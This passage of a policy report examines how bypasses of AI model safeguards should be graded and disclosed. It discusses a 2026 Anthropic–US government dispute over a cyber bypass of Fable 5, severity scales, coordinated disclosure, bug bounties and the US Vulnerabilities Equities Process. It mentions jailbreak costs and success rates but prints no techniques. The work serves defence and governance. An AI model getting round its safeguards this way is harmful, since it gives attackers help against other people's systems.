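By Anthropic's account, the bypass gives no capability gain, so the assessor stops at the first row and rates the finding CJS-0. All four rows count by the officials' account, and the level could be much higher. The disagreements in the lower rows matter only if the capability gain is more than zero.

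The officials' case rested partly on a fear that more dangerous bypasses would soon follow, but the scale rates only techniques that someone has already found. An assessor could perhaps raise the level by arguing that the weakness would take a long time to repair, but Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks, which weakens that argument.

The draft's discoverability row is flawed because it can support conflicting scores for the same bypass. Amazon's technique was quick to find, which points to a high score, but Amazon kept it confidential, which points to zero. CNAS writes that officials had also heard of bypasses by several other companies. If those companies found the same technique independently, Amazon's confidentiality gave little protection. The general approach also soon became public. Moussouris described it while defending Anthropic, and by 16 June Willison (2026),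 a software developer with a widely read blog, had repeated her description and agreed that fixing security bugs is part of a coding model's job. This publicity helps a developer argue that a bypass gives attackers little help, but it also raises the discoverability score.

CNAS's axes would not have resolved the disagreement. Assessors could probably have agreed that the bypass was limited to one field and needed several steps, but still have argued over unlocks for the same reason that Anthropic and the officials disagreed about capability gain.

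### Which tools count as the baseline

Anthropic counts "existing widely available tools" in the baseline, including weaker AI models. That leaves open whether a rival model counts only with its safeguards working, or also after someone has bypassed them. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably bypass the safeguards of four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), less than $300 was enough for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. If a bypass costs so little, it is hard to argue that the model without its safeguards is out of an attacker's reach.

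Attackers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, tested models on 1,849 prompts that sought help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time. These figures measure how often a model complies, but a compliant model may still write poor exploits, so assessors also need to know how good its answers are to establish the baseline.

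Reliability matters for the same reason. Under Anthropic's rule, a bypass scores lower on capability gain if its output often fails, so assessors should judge the comparison models by that standard too. Without success rates, Anthropic's comparison is better evidence of a small gain than of no gain, and under the stopping rule that difference decides whether the other axes count.

A comparison with other models can make a bypass seem more serious under one scoring system and less serious under another. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for reports of AI bypasses, scores them from 0 to 10. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a technique a higher score the more models and vendors it affects. But if several models give attackers the same help, Anthropic may treat that as a sign that a bypass of its own model adds little. Both approaches are reasonable, since 0DIN rates how widely a technique's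 effects spread and Anthropic rates what a bypass of one model adds.

Baselines also rise as other companies' models improve. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten UK AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network on which people or models practise attacks. A bypass of Fable 5 could therefore lose points between June and December even if Fable 5 stayed the same.

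This creates a problem for regulators because, if every developer's models improve together, attackers can become much more dangerous while each new bypass scores low. A developer can also lower its own future scores by releasing a capable model, and five of the eight models in Anthropic's exploit comparison were Anthropic's own. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the leading developers support, called this "baselining challenge" an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

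A fixed baseline would cause a different problem. Much ordinary debugging help would now look alarming compared with what the tools of 2021 could do, and if a government withdrew one model for providing it, attackers could still use all the others. The moving baseline is therefore the right one for deciding whether to restrict a particular model. To decide how well to protect power stations or banks, officials need to know what attackers can do in total, which a score for a single bypass doesn't measure.

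The two sides could settle much of this before a dispute starts by agreeing which models and tools to compare, whether their safeguards are on, and how many attempts each gets. For testing in general, Oathout and colleagues similarly recommend agreeing on what counts as a violation before the tests begin. The list would need frequent updates, but updating it is easier than negotiating one while a model is offline.

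### The demand to block every bypass

A severity scale is useful only if some bypasses are tolerable. Wired reported in June 2026 that US officials wanted Anthropic to block every bypass. Anthropic had said at launch that full robustness was "probably impossible" for any AI model, and outside experts agreed.

That same month, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Intuitively, people can phrase the same request in endless ways, and a finite set of rules cannot cover them all. According to Resilient Cyber, the proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

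The proof shows that the demand, as Wired described it, was unworkable, because in practice the only sure way to comply was to keep Fable 5 offline. But the proof establishes only that some bypass exists, not that anyone can find it easily or do much damage with it. Officials could still reasonably demand that a bypass take a lot of effort. FAR.AI's test, done after Anthropic repaired the safeguards, suggests that a developer can meet such a demand and that outsiders can check whether it has.

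### Objections to the developers' scale

Anthropic and its partners are writing a scale that will be used to judge their own products. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own scoring systems for flaws. The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic published the draft within days of the controls ending, and the draft's stopping rule favours the argument Anthropic had made in June. But CNAS, which does not sell models, also puts already-available capabilities at the bottom of its unlocks axis, and the ban on lowering a computed level works against developers. Measuring capability gain is sound, but letting that one axis end the scoring deserves more scrutiny than the rest of the draft.

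Other groups could write the severity scale. A Resilient Cyber article favours the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a non-profit group that sets widely used software security standards. The scoring project's founding members include people from NIST, the NSA, Anthropic and Google, as well as the article's author, who discloses this. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would instead have NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies write a common hazard scale and publish it within six months. That scale, patterned on nuclear hazard categories, would rate whole models, so officials would still need a way to rate an individual bypass.

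The history of CVSS suggests that a severity score can also mislead when it ignores how a system is used. The US government long used CVSS scores to set deadlines for repairing software, but its cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced that policy with a method that also considers how organisations use the software and whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The CJS scale gives a bypass a single level, even though the same bypass may do little harm in a customer-service chatbot and a great deal in an agent that can change a company's live systems.

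The four axes also don't include active use by attackers, although Anthropic gives it as an example of what would put a bypass in the most severe class. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately after confirming a bypass of that class. A developer can search its own records for use by attackers, but an intelligence agency may be the first to see the resulting attacks.

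Intelligence can also change the capability gain. An agency might know that a hostile group has no other capable model, or that the group already has better tools than the bypass provides. Anthropic's draft can easily take the first into account, because its reasons for raising a level are open-ended. Assessors would have to consider the second when they score the capability gain, because nobody may lower the level afterwards. But an agency that wants a model restricted has little incentive to volunteer that a group already has better tools.

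If officials raise a level because of intelligence they won't describe, the developer again faces a claim it cannot examine. The officials could still say which axis the intelligence affects and by how much, without revealing its source, and the developer could check the other axes. This requires a shared scale that both sides can read. In August 2026 the White House announced its own framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but did not release it publicly (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*).

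### Developments since July

The Frontier Model Forum released the main public successor to Anthropic's draft in November 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes a CVSS-style rating system that covers capability gains, scope, and how easy a bypass is to deploy. These correspond closely to three of Anthropic's axes, so the developers appear to be converging on one approach.

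That gives the approach wider industry support but does not make it independent. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of them were already working on Anthropic's draft. The list did not include xAI or any Chinese developer, even though Grok and Kimi both affect what attackers can do without Fable 5. There is no public sign that the US government has agreed to use either scale or replaced the demand to block every bypass with a severity threshold.

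## How far does coordinated vulnerability disclosure fit AI models?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) lets software companies and the people who find flaws in their products deal with a flaw without agreeing on how serious it is, which they often don't. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the software, called the vendor, and the public learns of it after a fix or a deadline. Much of this procedure also suits a bypass of an AI model's safeguards, but it works less well when the finder is a government, because the deadline depends on a threat to publish, and a government with secret evidence can't easily make that threat.

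### Steps and roles

Two international standards describe the vendor's side of the process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how it investigates and repairs the flaw in between. Luta Security's founder Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read Amazon's report on Fable 5, co-wrote both. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has taken reports of software flaws since 1988, adapted the second standard to its own experience in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. A typical case runs as follows:

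1. The finder, or someone acting for the finder, sends the vendor a report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report.
3. The vendor reproduces the flaw and decides how urgent it is compared with other reports.
4. The vendor develops and tests a patch or a workaround, and the finder confirms that it works. Until then, both sides keep the details private, which people in the field call an embargo.
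5. The vendor, the finder or both publish an advisory. It usually carries a CVE number, an identifier from a public catalogue that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.
6. The organisations that run the software install the fix.

A neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC can join at any stage, typically because the vendor isn't answering or the flaw affects several vendors. It checks the report, decides whether to take the case, and passes the details to everyone who can help with a solution. It also gives the vendor the finder's name, unless the finder asks it not to.

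### How a deadline gives the finder leverage

Without a deadline, a vendor can argue about a report for months under little pressure, since its customers don't know the flaw exists. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists, and it may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the 45 days start with the first attempt to contact the vendor, so ignoring CERT/CC's messages doesn't extend the deadline.

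A vendor that disputes the finding can have its statement published alongside CERT/CC's assessment, but it can't stop publication by disagreeing. The vendor therefore does best to have a fix ready by the deadline. Publication also discourages the finder from exaggerating, because other experts can test the claim.

Private finders use the same method and have typically allowed 90 days. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* describes a 2015 quarrel between Google and Microsoft after Google held to that limit and disclosed a flaw. Anthropic, which uses its models to find flaws in other people's software, is shortening its deadlines. For reports it sends from January 2027, it will publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45 (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). The old policy was based on the assumption that nobody else was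 likely to find the same flaw soon, which Anthropic says no longer holds now that AI models find so many flaws.

Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company generally accepts the software maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is. But if it has credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw, it aims for disclosure within seven days, whatever the maintainer thinks. If a maintainer hasn't replied after 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

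A deadline gives leverage only if the finder keeps to it. In November 2026 Anthropic was still holding serious reports that had passed its old 90-day limit, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days. The number of reports is also straining the disclosure system. By 2 November Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. Some of the reports may have been recent, but volunteer maintainers can't always work faster to meet a deadline.

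### Where a bypass doesn't fit

A bypass is harder to reproduce because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose a technique has a 1 in 20 chance of working on each independent attempt. A developer that tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no success, and it needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The developer could honestly report that the technique doesn't work while an attacker who keeps trying gets through. A useful report must therefore give the number of attempts and successes, as well as the model version and date, since the developer may have changed a safety classifier in the meantime.

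It is also harder to say when a bypass is fixed. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 doesn't block every attempt to use Amazon's technique. If 1% of attempts still got through, an attacker would need about a hundred tries on average to succeed. The finder and the developer could agree on a target beforehand, such as a maximum success rate over a set number of attempts. Without one, they have no agreed way to settle the dispute if the developer declares the bypass fixed and the finder disagrees.

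Publication is also riskier for AI models than for software, because the details of a blocked bypass may still help people find a variant that the classifier misses. The details of a software flaw are of limited use to attackers once most customers have installed the patch. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) suggests a compromise: full prompts and harmful outputs stay confidential, but the finder may describe the work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable period. The finder would keep most of their leverage, since the developer would still have to explain to its customers why the safeguards failed.

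Bypasses also lack a common identifier. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability by its harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. A bypass that gets a model to write an exploit fits this definition poorly, because it endangers someone else's systems and leaves the developer's intact. It is also unclear when a reworded technique counts as a new bypass, because neither version can be traced to a faulty line of code.

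If a shared reference number had existed in June 2026, officials could have used it to tell Anthropic in one line whether Amazon's report was the basis of their order, without describing the technique or naming Amazon.

A single bypass can affect several developers, so *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, argues that universal bypasses should be treated as coordination problems. The software industry has experience with this, since CERT/CC often handles flaws that affect many vendors. But everyone has to keep quiet until the slowest vendor is ready, and some AI developers have no working channel for receiving reports. If a bypass also works on an open-weight model, the embargo has no natural end because nobody can recall the model.

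The last step, however, is easier for a hosted model because customers have nothing to install. The embargo can therefore be shorter, and a developer that takes 90 days to block a dangerous bypass can't blame the delay on customers who are slow to update.

### Existing programmes and their terms

Few AI companies had prepared for reports of this kind by 2025. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

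Anthropic's terms depend on the type of flaw. Its main bug bounty, run through the platform HackerOne, pays for reports of security flaws in infrastructure and code. The May 2026 terms exclude bypasses, which finders should email to the company with enough detail to replicate them. A separate bounty covers bypasses related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants must be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement. They need Anthropic's consent to reveal a bypass, even one the company has already fixed.

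The newest programme, which covers cyber bypasses of Fable 5, came out of the dispute over that model. Anthropic announced it on 30 June, the day the export controls ended. Anyone may submit a bypass without signing a nondisclosure agreement. Finders may report the same technique to other developers and publish their findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, but they receive no payment. These terms are much more open than those for weapons-related bypasses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure is the likely reason, and the timing of the announcement supports their view.

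Anthropic sets stricter disclosure deadlines for other vendors than for itself. Under the terms of its main bounty, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, but it asks researchers to tell nobody else until it confirms in writing that they may, and it sets no deadline for that confirmation. When Anthropic finds a serious flaw in someone else's software, its policy will soon be to publish after 30 days.

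OpenAI also runs a bounty for bypasses of its biological safeguards, under a nondisclosure agreement that covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude bypasses from any disclosure programmes they run. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across disciplines and directs people to its in-product feedback buttons, which have no field for describing a technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of bypasses after seeing a few examples. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal bypass and included redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

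Both men have a stake in the subject, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper is describing his own treatment. But anyone can check the exclusions in the companies' published policies. The two men also suggest that a developer might prefer not to answer because a written record of a known risk could later help someone who sues it for negligence.

UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, published *From bugs to bypasses*, on how disclosure programmes for AI models should work, in September 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they recommended a clearly defined scope and reports that are easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers. They also advised developers to deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders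 to look for more. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* adds that a developer needs mature security management first, or it may mishandle the reports. The agencies left open how to judge severity without knowing where a model is in use, and how to handle attacks that work on several models.

Academic proposals go further towards a common system. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who test in good faith, and shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone affected. Researchers need legal protection because probing a model for harmful answers can violate the developer's terms of use. In July 2026 researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, though developers don't have to take part.

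Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearinghouse that would grade bypasses by a common standard and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. If one had existed in June 2026, the White House might have received Amazon's finding with an independent grade attached.

### A government as the finder

Governments can take part in CVD much like any other finder. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. Combined with other weaknesses, the flaws let an attacker impersonate the user under certain conditions, and CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. CAISI shared what it had found with OpenAI, which deployed fixes within one business day. UK AISI also found more than a dozen weaknesses in safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and shared them with OpenAI,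 which used the findings to improve its classifiers and other protections.

The Fable 5 case departed from the usual procedure at nearly every step:

| Step | Usual practice in CVD | Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Written, with steps to reproduce the flaw | Officials gave only verbal evidence; Anthropic had Amazon's report but no confirmation that the order relied on it |
| Time to respond | 30 to 90 days, or about seven if attackers are using the flaw | 90 minutes, according to a source on Anthropic's side |
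| Dispute over severity | The finder may publish, and the vendor can publish its reply | The government ordered a remedy while the dispute continued |
| Publication | An advisory after a fix or a deadline | Anthropic published its own account; the government published no technical finding |

CVD allows for urgency, but its shortest deadlines are for flaws that attackers are already using. Officials might argue that the risk was too urgent for the usual procedure, but no public evidence shows that anyone had used Amazon's technique to attack a target.

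The government could act so quickly because it didn't need a deadline to put pressure on the developer. Under CVD, a private finder can only threaten to publish, so it has to prepare evidence that will persuade others. This protects the developer, almost by accident, because its accuser must eventually show the evidence. The developer loses that protection when a government can order a shutdown without persuading anyone first.

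A government that wants to avoid issuing an order has less leverage over a developer than a private finder does if its evidence is classified. It can't credibly threaten to publish the technique, because doing so would expose its sources and help attackers. Officials can still announce that they have found a serious bypass, which may frighten customers, but outsiders can't test the claim. If the developer remains unconvinced, officials have few options besides their legal powers. Secrecy may therefore lead a government to issue orders where a private finder would have set a publication deadline.

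The opposite problem arises when a government wants to prevent or delay a repair, perhaps because it is watching someone who uses the bypass or wants to use it itself. British intelligence agencies, for example, say they keep some software flaws secret when they judge that this serves national security (NCSC). CVD can't prevent this because its deadlines start only when someone reports the flaw. Anthropic's reason for shortening its deadlines also applies here. If other people are increasingly likely to find the same flaw, a government that keeps a bypass secret runs a growing risk that an attacker will find it too.

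### Could a neutral coordinator help?

A coordinator could take the finding from the government, test it on the right version of the model, and give the developer a written report with a reference number. It could hide the original source, as CERT/CC does for finders who ask, which would have let officials protect their "trusted partner" as they wanted. It could also record both sides' views on severity and notify other developers whose models have the same weakness.

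Coordinated disclosure would work best for findings that are secret but not classified, as Amazon's report seems to have been. With classified evidence, the coordinator's staff would need clearances and could not share the technique with a developer who lacked them. They could still tell the developer whether they had reproduced the bypass and how often it worked. That would help settle whether the bypass exists but wouldn't give the developer enough information to build a targeted fix.

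None of the existing candidates for coordinator is equally independent of the government and the developer. CERT/CC is part of a research centre that the Pentagon sponsors, and its policy allows sponsors to receive information before publication. That may matter little when a private finder and a vendor disagree, but it would matter in a dispute between the US government and an American developer, and even more if the developer were in another country. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, its own clearinghouse for software flaws, which Moussouris describes as a body for coordinating scans, validating findings and setting repair priorities. Gold Eagle could pass information quickly between agencies and companies, but it could hardly be neutral about a finding that another part of the government had made. The Frontier Model Forum has the reverse problem, since its members are developers.

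Whichever body took the role would have no power to delay an order, so officials would have to agree in advance to consult it. The promises Anthropic published when the controls ended don't include such an agreement. The company promised to notify the government quickly of significant bypasses and to share its new safeguards for independent testing, but the list includes no promise by officials to tell Anthropic about bypasses they discover.

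## What does the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process show about flaws a government keeps secret?

Since 2010 the US government has had a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), for deciding whether to tell a software company about a flaw that government agencies have found in its product. Agencies weigh how useful the flaw is for spying, military operations or police work against the danger of leaving it open. The "equities" are the interests that each agency has at stake. The rules favour disclosure, but the company takes no part and some flaws skip the review. There is no public ruling on whether the process covers bypasses of AI models.

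### How the board decides

The VEP was itself secret until 2014. That year Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that websites use to encrypt traffic. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this and, to support the denial, revealed that the government had a process that favored disclosing flaws. ODNI didn't mention that agencies had not followed it for years. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser Michael Daniel says that only the NSA was reviewing flaws between 2010 and 2013, and not in the way the charter required.

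The White House published the current charter in November 2017. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) reports that experts had been demanding more openness, especially after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools.

Under the charter, a review starts when an agency learns of a flaw that is both newly discovered and not publicly known. A flaw counts as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it, so the process deals only with flaws the vendor can't yet repair. The agency sends a description to the executive secretariat, a role the NSA fills, and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five business days to say whether the decision affects them and whether they agree with the recommendation. If they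 disagree, their experts try to resolve the disagreement before it goes to the Equities Review Board.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce, Defense, the CIA, ODNI and the White House budget office. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department, and the FBI through Justice. The board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. An agency that loses the vote can contest the result through the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.

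The charter groups the interests to weigh under four headings. The defensive questions include how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. The board weighs these against how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, military and police work, and considers whether agencies could get the same result another way. It also considers how the government's relations with industry and other countries would change if they learned that it had known about the flaw. The charter does not assign weights to these questions. Katie Moussouris, who once worked on security strategy at Microsoft, doubts that officials can answer the defensive questions reliably. She told Zero Day that even a vendor struggles to find out how many medical devices or bank machines contain a piece of its code.

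If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that found it should tell the vendor within about seven business days and then follow up on the repair. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year until it chooses to disclose the flaw, the flaw becomes public, or the flaw is fixed some other way. If an agency learns that criminals or a foreign government are exploiting a flaw the board kept secret, the board has one business day to reconsider.

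The board can also choose an option between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret. It can warn selected organisations, limit how agencies use the flaw, or share advice on protection without describing the flaw. Such options would suit some model bypasses. Officials could tell a developer what kind of output to block without revealing the technique, although the developer would then struggle to test its fix.

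The vendor has no seat on the board and no right to see the evidence, submit arguments or appeal. Usually it doesn't know about the review. Commerce or Treasury may speak for business, but neither represents a particular company. The charter's commercial question is about the government's relations with industry, not the vendor's losses. A vendor can go to court only if it learns that a secret flaw may exist, and Mozilla's attempt in 2016 failed.

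### Exemptions, and the FBI's iPhone tool

The board does not review some flaws. According to Zero Day, these include flaws that an agency buys under a nondisclosure agreement and flaws that a foreign agency shares under a memorandum of understanding. Sellers usually want a nondisclosure agreement so that they can sell the same flaw to other customers. The 2017 charter allows exceptions for partner agreements and sensitive operations, but the annex with the details is classified. Agencies must still report the exempt flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many there are.

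An agency can also have nothing to submit because it bought a tool without learning how it works. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI wanted to open an iPhone one of the attackers had used. In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to help, and Apple resisted. The FBI dropped the case on 28 March because an outside company had sold it a tool that could open the phone. Senator Dianne Feinstein later said the tool cost $900,000.

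In April 2016 the FBI announced that it would not submit its method of opening the phone for review. The FBI had bought the right to use the tool, but not the rights to its technical details or to information about any flaw it relied on. Without those details, the board could not assess the method and Apple did not know what to fix. A 2021 Washington Post investigation found that the tool depended partly on a flaw in code that Apple had taken from Mozilla. A routine Mozilla update closed the flaw, apparently by accident, a month or two after the FBI opened the phone.

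A government could easily buy a model bypass on the same terms. Companies already pay researchers for bypasses, and a contractor could sell an agency a service that returns answers the model's safeguards are meant to block, without revealing how it gets them. The agency would know that the safeguards had failed but could not tell the developer how.

### A flaw that leaked and a flaw the NSA disclosed

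The strongest evidence against keeping flaws is EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows network file sharing. Former officials told The Washington Post that the agency used the tool for more than five years and debated whether it was too dangerous to keep. No public record shows whether the full board reviewed the flaw.

The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its EternalBlue tool. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. On 12 May criminals used it to spread WannaCry, which encrypts a computer's files and demands a ransom. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts, and NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled. The US government later blamed North Korea.

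In June 2017 a second attack, NotPetya, used the same Windows flaw, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the new VEP charter was released amid concern about the government losing control of tools that exploit such flaws.

Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, but many victims had not installed it. Users of a hosted AI model don't have to install patches, but its developer, like Microsoft, can't start a repair until someone describes the flaw. If a government's collection of bypasses for several models leaked, all of their developers would have to start work that day.

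The NSA handled another Windows flaw, CVE-2020-0601, differently. The flaw was in how Windows checked certain digital certificates, which computers use to confirm who wrote a program or runs a website. An attacker could forge a certificate to make malicious software appear to come from a trusted company. The NSA reported the flaw to Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 January 2020 and, for the first time, publicly credited the agency with finding a flaw. The same day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian agencies to install the patch within ten business days. Researchers published working demonstrations of the attack almost immediately, but nothing on the scale of WannaCry followed.

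This case shows that an intelligence agency can give a vendor enough information to fix a flaw without revealing how it found it. The flaw was in Microsoft's code, so Microsoft could confirm the report without knowing the NSA's methods. A bypass of an AI model's safeguards is harder to separate from the method of finding it, but if the agency can supply one working example, the developer can test it without knowing that method.

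### The published figures

ODNI's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gives the latest public figures, which cover the fiscal year that ended in September 2023. The government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public through the VEP that year. Of these, 29 were new submissions, and the other ten were flaws that the board had kept secret in an earlier year and then reconsidered. Congress also requires a count of the flaws that vendors later patched, but ODNI reports that the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

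The appendix omits how many flaws the board reviewed, how many it kept secret, and how many skipped the review. Congress's intelligence committees should receive some of these figures in a classified report, but Senator Ron Wyden's office told Zero Day that even this isn't enough for proper oversight. An aide said the public still doesn't know how often agencies that want to use a flaw outvote those that want it fixed, or how many decisions come from appeals. The law also calls for public figures going back to 2018, but ODNI had released only the 2023 figures.

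Officials have long said that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. If that held for new submissions in 2023, the 29 disclosures would mean the board kept about three at most. Kept flaws accumulate, however. A 2017 RAND study of one private collection found that flaws typically lasted about seven years before someone disclosed them or a software update happened to remove them. At three a year, the government would hold about 20 at any time, plus those that skipped the review. The ten older flaws it released in 2023 would equal more than three years of additions at that rate, so the board may have kept more in earlier years.

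RAND also estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of such a collection each year. At that rate, they would find roughly a third within seven years. The government presumably knows how often outsiders find the flaws it keeps, and publishing the rate would help people judge the risk of keeping them. If outsiders' discoveries led to the ten reversals in 2023, for example, the danger would be greater than if the agencies had stopped needing those flaws.

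### Pressure from AI systems that find flaws

These estimates come from a time when people found most flaws by hand. By 13 November 2026, more than 100,000 flaws had been disclosed that year, more than double the total for 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, *Bugmageddon?*, 2026). Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reported in May that reviewers had confirmed more than 1,500 critical flaws found with Anthropic's Mythos, and that almost 100 of them had patches. Most flaws that private companies find this way never enter the VEP, because the companies tell the vendor directly.

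But the government uses the same tools. The NSA has reportedly been testing Mythos on Microsoft software (Curry, 2026, *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*). Any new flaw it finds that way should go through the VEP, which probably wasn't built to handle as many flaws as these tools can find. If an agency submitted 1,500 flaws and the board spent ten minutes on each, the review would take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. If a rule automatically sent most flaws to the vendor, the board could focus on those that an agency especially wanted to keep secret.

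AI also makes it harder to keep a flaw secret. In August 2026 the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy fixed a flaw in web software he helps maintain. Within minutes of posting the proposed fix, he saw strangers probing his server for that exact flaw. Madhavapeddy (2026) reports in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that his AI agents could find the exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw. If officials announce that a model has a dangerous bypass but withhold the technique, even a general description may help attackers, and the developer needs more than that to find the problem quickly.

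Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, summarises an argument by the cryptographer Matthew Green that technology companies could use AI to find and patch flaws before anyone turns them into working attacks. If that left agencies with fewer flaws to use, they might argue harder in the VEP to keep each remaining one secret, because replacements would be scarce. But a secret flaw would also be worth less if the vendor's own AI was likely to find it within months.

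In September 2026, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argued in *After the Flood* that the process must change because of the coming flood of flaws. Daniel is the former adviser who described the process's failures before 2014. The security company Rapid7 has also called for an update. There is no public sign that the government has revised the 2017 charter in response. According to *Policy Pulse*, a presidential memorandum on companies' cyber operations, issued in August, did not mention vulnerability disclosure.

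### Does a model bypass count as a vulnerability?

The charter's broad definition of a vulnerability includes any weakness that someone could exploit in an information system or its components, such as security procedures and internal controls. A hosted AI model is an information system, and its safety classifiers and access checks are controls, so a technique that gets past them exploits a weakness. On this reading, a new bypass belongs in the process if the developer doesn't know about it.

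This reading also fits the charter's purpose of protecting the public, critical infrastructure and the economy. A bypass that helped criminals break into hospital networks could do as much damage as many ordinary software flaws. It would be odd if the NSA had to tell Microsoft about a minor error in Windows but did not have to consider telling an AI developer about a universal bypass.

But the charter also lists things that don't count, such as misusing a device's available features to make it operate in a non-standard way. A lawyer for an intelligence agency could argue that this describes a bypass. The user enters text through the normal interface, without breaking into the developer's computers or causing any code to malfunction, and the model responds as it was trained to, although not as the developer wanted.

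The agency could also make the weaker argument that bypasses in general are public knowledge, since Anthropic said at launch that some were inevitable. Microsoft also knows that Windows has undiscovered flaws, but that doesn't make any particular flaw publicly known. A repair depends on whether the developer knows about this specific technique.

The exclusion for misused features is the more serious obstacle. It was probably written for devices that anyone can misuse through their ordinary settings, whereas safeguards exist to stop certain uses. The better reading is therefore that bypassing a deliberate safeguard counts as a vulnerability, but finding a harmful use that the developer never tried to block does not. But an agency that wanted to keep a bypass secret could defend the opposite reading, and the developer would have no chance to object. The White House could settle the question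 by adding a sentence to the charter.

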